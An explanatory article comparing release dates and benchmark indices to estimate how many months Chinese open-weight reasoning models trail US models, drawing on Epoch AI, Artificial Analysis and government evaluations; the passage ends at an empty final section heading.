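# The time lag between US reasoning models and comparable Chinese open-weight models

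## The models compared and the dates between them

The lag between US reasoning models and comparable Chinese open-weight models is the time from a US company's release of a model to a Chinese company's release of one that performs as well and that anyone can download. People use it as a rough gauge of how far Chinese AI trails American AI, and often cite it in arguments over US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Published estimates range from about two months to about ten. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about how to measure ability, and some comes from the choice of start and end dates.

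### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely.

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning during training and with the time the trained model spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on a single try and o1-preview solved 44.6%. When o1-preview answered each problem 64 times and its most common answer was counted, it solved 56.7%. A stronger version, o1, which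 OpenAI described that day but did not release, solved 74.4% on a single try.

OpenAI hid the raw chains of reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason, so other laboratories knew what the method could do but not how to reproduce it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave an ordinary language model a question, sampled 16 answers, and used simple rules to check each final answer against the known one. Each answer then got an "advantage", a number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving aside a further reward for correct formatting). The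 average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The experimental model trained this way, R1-Zero, saw no worked solutions to imitate during this training. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. DeepSeek-R1 itself had further rounds of training for readability and general tasks.

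### Open weights and Chinese models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A company that keeps them private sells access through its own app or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the company's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify.

Developers of open-weight models do not always disclose their training data. *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, NVIDIA's catalogue page for a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists the training data as undisclosed. Licences also differ. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Moonshot added a clause for its K2 model that requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).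 The largest models are also too big for many people to run. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes.

"Chinese" and "open-weight" have come to mean nearly the same thing in this debate. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed that all the open models under discussion in the previous 12 months came from China, whereas earlier they had almost always been Meta's Llama models. But the research group Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API, and US companies have also published open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December 2026. The lag of Chinese models could therefore differ from the lag of open-weight models.

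Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and its open Qwen3 reasoning model from July 2025 scored almost the same on Epoch AI's composite index of many benchmarks, at 145.28 and 145.26, though the Qwen3-Max score has a wide uncertainty range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored lower, at 139.64. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Ergo 175 days behind the best closed models on the day its weights were released, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

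### The chronology

| Date | Model | Developer | What became available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI (US) | ChatGPT, and API for selected users |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek (China) | Chat website only |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba (China) | Weights |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) | ChatGPT; API on 17 December |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 | OpenAI (US) | Announcement only |
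| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | Weights, website and API |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI (US) | General release |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | General release |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | Weights and API |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Weights |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Announcement; weights on 27 July |
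| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | API; weights on 4 November |

The end date for DeepSeek-R1 is about as clear as for any of these releases, because the weights, the website and the API all went live together. DeepSeek (2025) announced it as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The lag depends on which o1 release is used as the start date. R1 came 130 days after o1-preview, 46 days after OpenAI released the full o1 in ChatGPT, and 34 days after o1 reached OpenAI's API.

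The paper compares its model with the API version of o1 from 17 December, which was released 34 days earlier. That interval is a poor measure of catching up, because ChatGPT subscribers had already been using o1 for 12 days by 17 December, and OpenAI had published scores for o1 in September, on the day of the preview. The 130 days from the release of o1-preview are a better measure of how long a Chinese laboratory needed once it was clear that the method worked, even though o1-preview was the weaker model. o1 itself had been on the market for 46 days when a free rival appeared.

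Raschka also gets 130 days, using a different method. He counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded the open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For R1, that first day is the release date of o1-preview, so R1 scored no higher than o1-preview on the index. If R1 had beaten o1-preview and only equalled o1, the lag would have been 46 days.

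The gap between a model's announcement and its release can be longer than the lag being measured. OpenAI released o3 117 days after announcing it on 20 December 2024, while Raschka's figure for Kimi K3's lag is 95 days. Epoch AI's model table lists both a publication date and a version release date, so the time a Chinese model took to match o3 differs by almost four months depending on which date is used.

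The lag could also be measured from an even earlier date, the day each model finished training. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. If American companies hold finished models longer than Chinese companies do, release dates understate the lag in know-how. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives this objection little weight. It notes that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training, so long delays are not new and cannot easily explain why open models have lately seemed to catch up faster. That is a fair answer about the trend, but the size of the lag remains uncertain because outsiders rarely learn when training ended.

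The choice of end date usually matters less. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available on Moonshot's API on 23 October 2026 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and the weights followed 12 days later. Raschka counts 64 days for that model, from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to the release of the weights; counting to the API release would give 52. Fortune (2026) dates the unveiling of Kimi K3 to 16 July, 11 days before its weights, so counting to the unveiling would cut Raschka's 95 days to 84. The effect is bigger for the first Chinese reasoning models. DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website 69 days after o1-preview and said it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, but nobody could download it. Alibaba released the much smaller QwQ-32B-Preview, with weights, 77 days after o1-preview.

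The API release date is the right one for judging what Chinese companies can build. For open-weight models, the right date is when the weights are published, because only then can people run the model without the developer's permission. From here on, "lag at release" means the time between the release of the first public model to reach a given score and the publication of the follower's weights. The "running lag" is counted from the same starting date to any later day, so it grows daily until a better follower appears. K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at release and had grown to 93 by 3 December 2026.

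### What the developers claimed

These calculations hold only if the Chinese model matched the US one, and for R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking the first evidence of that came from their developers. Guo and colleagues compared R1 with o1 on about twenty benchmarks, leaving blanks where OpenAI had published no score. The table shows the four most cited benchmarks and two on which R1 did badly.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
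|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems (%) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Practical coding (%) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts (%) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1's two wins over o1 are very small. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems across its two papers, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and R1's lead amounts to about a fifth of a problem. It is reasonable to call the two models level in mathematics, and they are also close in competitive programming. R1 did worse in science. Its 71.5% on GPQA Diamond was below o1's score and also below the 73.3% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview in September. R1 was far behind o1 on SimpleQA.

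Guo and colleagues used OpenAI's published scores for o1 because they had trouble reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China, so the two columns come from different testers. They removed training text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question, but acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases. Benchmarks from before 2024, including MATH-500, may therefore have leaked into the training data.

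Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking 91 days after GPT-5 and claimed that it outscored GPT-5 on two benchmarks. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reported 44.9% against GPT-5's 41.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. It also reported 60.2% against 54.9% on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. The models had access to tools such as web search in both tests, and Moonshot had built K2 Thinking to make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row.

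Without the tools, K2 Thinking fell behind GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam (23.9% to 26.3%), according to the fuller table of results that NVIDIA reproduces. K2 Thinking also trailed on GPQA (84.5% to 85.7%), the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro (84.6% to 87.1%), and SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs (71.3% to 74.9%). It trailed by a wide margin on the medical test HealthBench (58.0 to 67.2).

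According to Moonshot's footnotes, GPT-5's 41.7% on Humanity's Last Exam comes from Moonshot's own run with tools on the text-only questions, the same set it gave K2 Thinking. OpenAI's official score for GPT-5 with tools is 35.2%, on the full set of questions. Using the text-only score made the comparison fairer and less flattering to K2 Thinking. Moonshot also blocked its model from visiting Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets where test answers can leak. K2 Thinking scored 44.9% with the site blocked and 51.3% with it unblocked, a difference of 6.4 points, which is twice its lead over GPT-5. The BrowseComp comparison is looser because Moonshot ran its own model with up to 300 steps per question but took GPT-5's score from published results.

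Both companies reported benchmarks on which their models lost, and neither set of numbers looks invented, but other tests have given quite different results. Cloutier and colleagues built a composite score from benchmarks of the same period, most of which they ran independently, and R1 scored 12.1 points below o1. By that measure, open models closed the gap only with DeepSeek's updated R1 of 28 May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. DeepSeek's own comparison gives a lag of 34 days, counted from o1's release in the API. Most of the difference between the two estimates depends on whether R1 had already matched o1 in January 2025, which in turn depends on whether a few benchmarks chosen by the developer can show that two models are comparable.

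## How a common scale turns scores into months

A composite index combines many benchmark results into one score per model, which avoids the problem of hand-picked benchmarks. With all models on the same scale, one can look up when the leaders first reached a follower's score. The lag in months still depends on what one measures and what counts as a match.

Besides the lag at release and the running lag, a common scale gives the score gap, which is the difference in points between the leader and the follower on one date. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's running lag had grown from 64 days to 93. On that date it scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, the scale that Raschka uses, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so the score gap was 31 points. The score gap changes only when one side releases a better model, whereas the running lag grows every day.

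An average of running lags is always higher than an average of lags at release. If a new best open model appears every 80 days, the running lag grows by 80 days before each release resets it, so on average it is about 40 days longer than the lag at release. Some published estimates average the running lag over days and others give the lag at release, so they can differ by more than a month even if they agree on every score.

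### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI bases its estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. Comparing AI models poses the same problem because old benchmarks become too easy to distinguish new models, and few people run old models on new benchmarks. A plain average of scores would therefore compare results on different tests.

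Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but models far above its difficulty all score near 100%, and models far below it all score near zero.

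Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores it has collected. Two models with few benchmarks in common can still be compared, because each shares benchmarks with other models. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a model doesn't rate higher just for being newer or using more computing power. A model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%.

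The raw capabilities have no natural unit, so Epoch shifts and stretches them to give Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale arbitrary but says that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. If that still holds, a model 8 points behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

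Two models with equal Epoch Capabilities Index scores can be good at different things, much as DeepSeek-R1 equalled o1 in mathematics but fell far behind it on obscure facts. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the model to four separate abilities, partly because some benchmarks that are trivial for people are hard for AI, which does not fit a single scale of difficulty.

### Why old scores change

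Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. The table shows six models' scores from four sets that Epoch published. For October 2025, when Epoch scored each reasoning setting separately, the table gives the high-effort scores for o1 and o3.

| Model | October 2025 | End of 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
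| o1-preview | 134.62 | 135.25 | 135.97 | 135.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 137.97 | 139.33 | 139.86 | 139.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139.63 | 141.75 | 142.19 | 141.97 |
| o1 | 140.56 | 142.28 | 142.83 | 142.67 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | not yet released | 145.05 | 145.60 | 146.11 |
| o3 | 144.16 | 146.76 | 147.27 | 147.06 |

Between October 2025 and May 2026, o3's score rose by about 3 points. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so the gap between them shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7. Comparing scores from different columns gives false results. For example, the May 2025 version of R1 scores slightly below o1 in every column, but its May 2026 score (142.19) is higher than o1's October 2025 score (140.56).

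Even within one column, small revisions can change whether a model counts as having caught up. In May 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.67 points below o3. By September it was 0.95 points below, close enough to count as equal under one of Epoch's rules.

### What counts as catching up

That rule comes from Epoch AI's comparison of the US and China, which covers 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch lists the models that set a national record when they came out and drops the first from each country. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds the last time the leading US model was no better, treating scores within 1 point as equal. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The 14-month maximum came before reasoning models, when no Chinese model matched GPT-4 until May 2024.

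Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison of open and closed models covers almost the same years but gives an average lag of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch rounds to 3. For this comparison, Epoch averaged the lag across score levels and counted an open model as matching a closed one if the difference in their scores was not statistically significant.

The studies that estimated lags of 3.5 and 7 months compare different groups of models, so their results don't necessarily conflict about China. The October study includes Meta's open models. By Epoch's ratings, Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller companion to o1-preview. During those weeks the open-closed lag was zero, but Chinese models were still behind. The US-China study also includes Chinese models that can't be downloaded, though this matters less because nearly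 all the leading Chinese models are open.

Epoch AI's May 2026 study, which covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, is the most relevant of the three to recent reasoning models. It works as follows:

1. For each day, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. It resamples its benchmark results at random, allowing repeats, and refits the whole index. It does this many times, and each refit (a "bootstrap sample") gives every model a slightly different score.
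3. In each refit, it compares the open model with every earlier closed leader. The open model has caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits.
4. It finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model passed that test, and counts the days since then.

The average was 4 months. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average rose to 6 months.

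The 5% rule is lenient because it counts an open model as level even when the closed model scores higher in 95 of 100 refits. That suits the question of when we can no longer be confident that the open model is behind, but most people who quote the figure want to know when it probably caught up. A model with few benchmark results also reaches the 5% mark more easily, because its score varies widely from one refit to the next. Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the study, has a central estimate of 151.60 and a 90% interval from 148.44 to 159.28, which extends above GPT-5.5's central estimate of 158.22. Comparing models within the same refit removes the errors they share, but a lot of noise remains.

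The study's score gap provides a check on the 4-month estimate. Over the same period, open models trailed by an average of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. In a separate analysis using scores from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, 8 points take 8/14 of a year, or about 7 months, with an interval of 6 to 9 months. Four months would correspond to fewer than 5 points. The conversion is rough because the frontier moves in jumps, but it suggests that the 4-month estimate is low largely because of the lenient rule, and that 6 months is more accurate.

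In a later update that covers only cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months. The update is dated 16 October 2026 and listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

### Four worked examples

The effect of the matching rule is easiest to see with individual models. The table uses Epoch's May 2026 scores to show how many days passed between a US model's release (in the API, for o1) and the release of the first Chinese model to score within 1 point of it, and of the first to score higher.

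| US model | ECI | Within 1 point | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 135.97 | DeepSeek-R1: 130 days | DeepSeek-R1: 130 days |
| o1 | 142.83 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025): 162 days | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: 220 days |
| o3 | 147.27 | DeepSeek-V3.2: 229 days | Kimi K2.5: 286 days |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | Qwen 3.6 Plus (API only): 236 days | Kimi K2.6: 256 days |

The January 2025 version of R1 scored 139.86, nearly 4 points above o1-preview and 3 below o1. On this evidence, DeepSeek overstated R1's performance when it claimed the model was "on par" with o1. The updated R1 of 28 May 2025 came within 0.64 points of o1, which counts as a match under the 1-point rule. In July, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking clearly beat o1 with a score of 145.81. The lag differs between the two rules by 58 days for o1 and 57 days for o3.

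Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had presented as a rival to GPT-5, scored 145.60, below even o3. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 with 148.22 on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after o3's general release. That lag is close to the top of the published range, and Epoch calculated its 4-month average from the same scores.

These examples measure how long each US model stayed ahead of every Chinese model, which differs slightly from the lag of the Chinese model that ended its lead. When Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 after 256 days, it also passed GPT-5 Pro (150.21), which was only 195 days old. The first model to reach K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), released 153 days before K2.6. A new Chinese model usually scores between two frontier models, and its lag is shorter when counted from the release of the higher-scoring one.

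Epoch's US-China study appears to count a Chinese model's lag from the release of the US model that scored just below it. R1 scored between o1-preview and o1, and it came out 130 days after o1-preview but only 34 days after o1 reached the API. The study's minimum lag of 4 months fits the 130 days well, and it could not have been that long if Epoch had counted from o1's release.

### The same rule on a different index

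Raschka counts from the model above. He used the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index from version to version, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. By his count, most major open models were two to six months behind at release. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released before the first reasoning models, was 71 days behind. He doesn't account for uncertainty, so a one-point difference can change the starting date.

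*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), applies the same rule to a fixed version of the Intelligence Index. On that scale, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Fixing the version makes the scores comparable, but the tests suit today's models, so models from 2023 all score low and their ranking is unreliable.

Applying this rule to Epoch's September 2026 scores shows how much depends on the index alone.

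| Chinese model | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 34 days |
| GLM-5.2 | about 103 days | 210 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | 144 days |

R1 looks much closer to the frontier on the ECI than on the Progress Index, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 look further away. For R1, the whole difference comes from o1-preview, which reached R1's level on the Progress Index but scored lower than R1 on the ECI. R1's lag on the ECI therefore starts from o1 instead.

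The disagreement over Kimi K3 is less serious than it looks. K3 has an ECI of 157.33, just below GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.55, so its lag is counted from GPT-5.4 Pro's release on 5 March 2026. If K3 had scored 1.3 points more, its lag would have been counted from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April and would have been 95 days, the same as Raschka's figure. That higher score is within K3's 90% interval of 154.74 to 159.70, so it can't be ruled out from the ECI scores.

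The same explanation does not work for GLM-5.2, because its ECI is 152.02 and the upper end of its interval, 154.01, is still below GPT-5.4's score of 156.49. The two indices give different measures of how good GLM-5.2 is, which changes its lag from about three and a half months to seven.

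## What held-out and specialised tests show

Most of the benchmarks behind these indices are public, so the indices may understate the lag. Benchmark questions and answers spread across the web and end up in training data, and filters like the one DeepSeek used for R1 miss paraphrased copies. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a known test and keep whichever version of the model scores best on it.

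All laboratories probably do some of this, so it distorts the measured lag only if followers do more of it than leaders. Epoch AI (2026) considers that plausible and gives it as one reason its 4-month estimate may be too low. Large US companies have many business customers who show them where their models fail, whereas a challenger may depend more on published scores to get noticed. A held-out benchmark, whose questions are not public, makes leaks and tuning much harder.

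### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering five domains (CAISI, 2026). Two of the benchmarks were held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI built. In this test, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and the result is checked with hidden tests. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen.

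To combine the results, CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory, which works like Epoch's formula without the slope. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ), so a stronger model's odds exceed a weaker model's by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts θ to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times V4's. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

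| Benchmark (% solved) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
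| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI judged V4 similar to GPT-5, which was released 260 days earlier, and estimated the lag at about 8 months.

The whole disagreement comes from the first three benchmarks in the table, which DeepSeek's technical report did not include. On those, V4 averages 41%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. On the other six, V4 averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%, which agrees with DeepSeek's account.

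The table only partly supports the idea that V4 was tuned for the public tests and did worse on the private ones for that reason. V4 did worst on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, though CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, also has nearly the same profile as V4, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. PortBench may just be harder and better at separating strong models from middling ones.

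The mathematics tests can't separate the four models, which all score at least 90%. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so V4's 97% corresponds to about one mistake. There is a gap on harder problems. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a mostly private set of research-level problems. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems that its rivals have not, which may have helped GPT-5.2 Pro.

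The single factor of 12 also doesn't show how uneven the results are. The two models have equal odds on PUMaC. Even on the first three benchmarks, GPT-5.5's overall odds are only 4 to 5 times V4's, partly because each benchmark score includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard tasks that neither solves.

### Objections to CAISI's result

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they have to trust that its tasks are fair and its scoring works. However, CAISI ran V4 on its own rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It also gave every model the same token budget, which is fair in one sense but ignores price. In the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, 100 million tokens cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.19 dollars with V4, so V4 could have made many more attempts for the same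 money.

The choice of domains also affects the result, because CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each in V4's evaluation. If only the nine benchmarks counted, this weighting would give half the total weight to the three on which V4 did worst. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points in a plain average of the nine and by 8 points in an average by domain, so the weighting explains only part of the gap.

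CAISI is also part of a government that sees China as a rival. Its announcement of its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, included a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In response to suspicion of bias, CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not select tests by their results. That rules out dropping tests on which V4 did well. The suite could still have favoured American strengths from the start, although hacking and software engineering are ordinary subjects to test.

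CAISI's earlier evaluations found the same division between domains. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later and found it slightly ahead of GPT-5 on the SMT mathematics test (93.1% to 91.8%) but far behind on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks (40.0% to 73.5%). K2 Thinking was also behind Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older, on SWE-bench Verified (56.2% to 66.7%). CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

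Those benchmarks are public, so leaked questions can't be the main reason for the gaps. Chinese models had the most trouble with agent tasks, which require many steps and the use of tools.

CAISI's next general evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released 187 days earlier. That gap is much closer to the model's lag of about seven months on Epoch's index than to the three and a half on the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI is very unlikely to have set out to make GLM-5.2 look bad, since it used a special prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%.

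### Private and public benchmarks compared

A larger set of results, covering 17 benchmarks, allows a more direct comparison of private and public tests. Eight of the benchmarks are private or mostly private, nine are public, and most of the data come from Epoch AI's collection. Each benchmark has a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. For example, R1 crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross, and each of those gives a lag of 4.3 months.

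This produces about 110 measurements. By these measurements, open models in spring 2026 were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Counting only Chinese open models makes little difference for the period since July 2024.

The difference is large, but tuning may not explain all of it, because private benchmarks also test different things from public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks, for instance, are private, so nobody can tell whether open models do worse on them because the questions are secret or because the puzzles are hard. Another problem is that few benchmarks have results for every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would probably have crossed each threshold sooner, and people reviewed those judgements and overruled some.

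Private tests can also be unfair to open models. Testing a closed model requires sending the questions to its developer's servers, where the developer may see them. With an open model, evaluators often use an outside hosting company to keep the questions confidential, and a faulty installation there can lower the score without anyone noticing. Both effects lengthen the measured lag. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the Chinese models itself.

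The estimate of 8 to 10 months is therefore probably somewhat too long, and the estimate of 4 to 6 months is probably too short if open developers tune harder for public tests. CAISI's figures, about 8 months for V4 and 6 for GLM-5.2, mostly fall between these two ranges.

### Cybersecurity and other specialised tests

Governments pay particular attention to the lag in cybersecurity, because it is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports results from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each covering a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost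 seven months older. V4 was five months behind on the short tasks. On the main simulated network it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) interpreted the larger gap on the networks as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores on narrow tests suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI found a similar pattern. UK AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model may stall either for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

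Kimi K3's results against US models varied by test. The day after K3's announcement on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website or app that users see. On Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity.

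A week later the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The benchmark tests whether models can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks.

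These are score gaps, and the institutes did not convert them to months. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used the same benchmark and reported a score of 40.7% for GPT-5.5, which allows a rough lower limit on K3's lag. K3 had not reached that score when its weights came out, 95 days after GPT-5.5, so it lagged by more than three months on this test. The comparison is imperfect because GLM-5.2's own score differs by about 3 points between the two assessments, but that difference is too small to change the result.

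Epoch AI's later estimate of 6 to 7 months, from October 2026, comes from a version of its index built only on cybersecurity benchmarks, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In September, Epoch had found a similar lag of about 7 months on a very different test, which used 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture to test visual and spatial reasoning. That is a small sample, but the agreement is more interesting because nothing about the test suggests that Chinese developers had neglected it for political reasons or that US companies had prepared for it.

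### Whether the lag is growing

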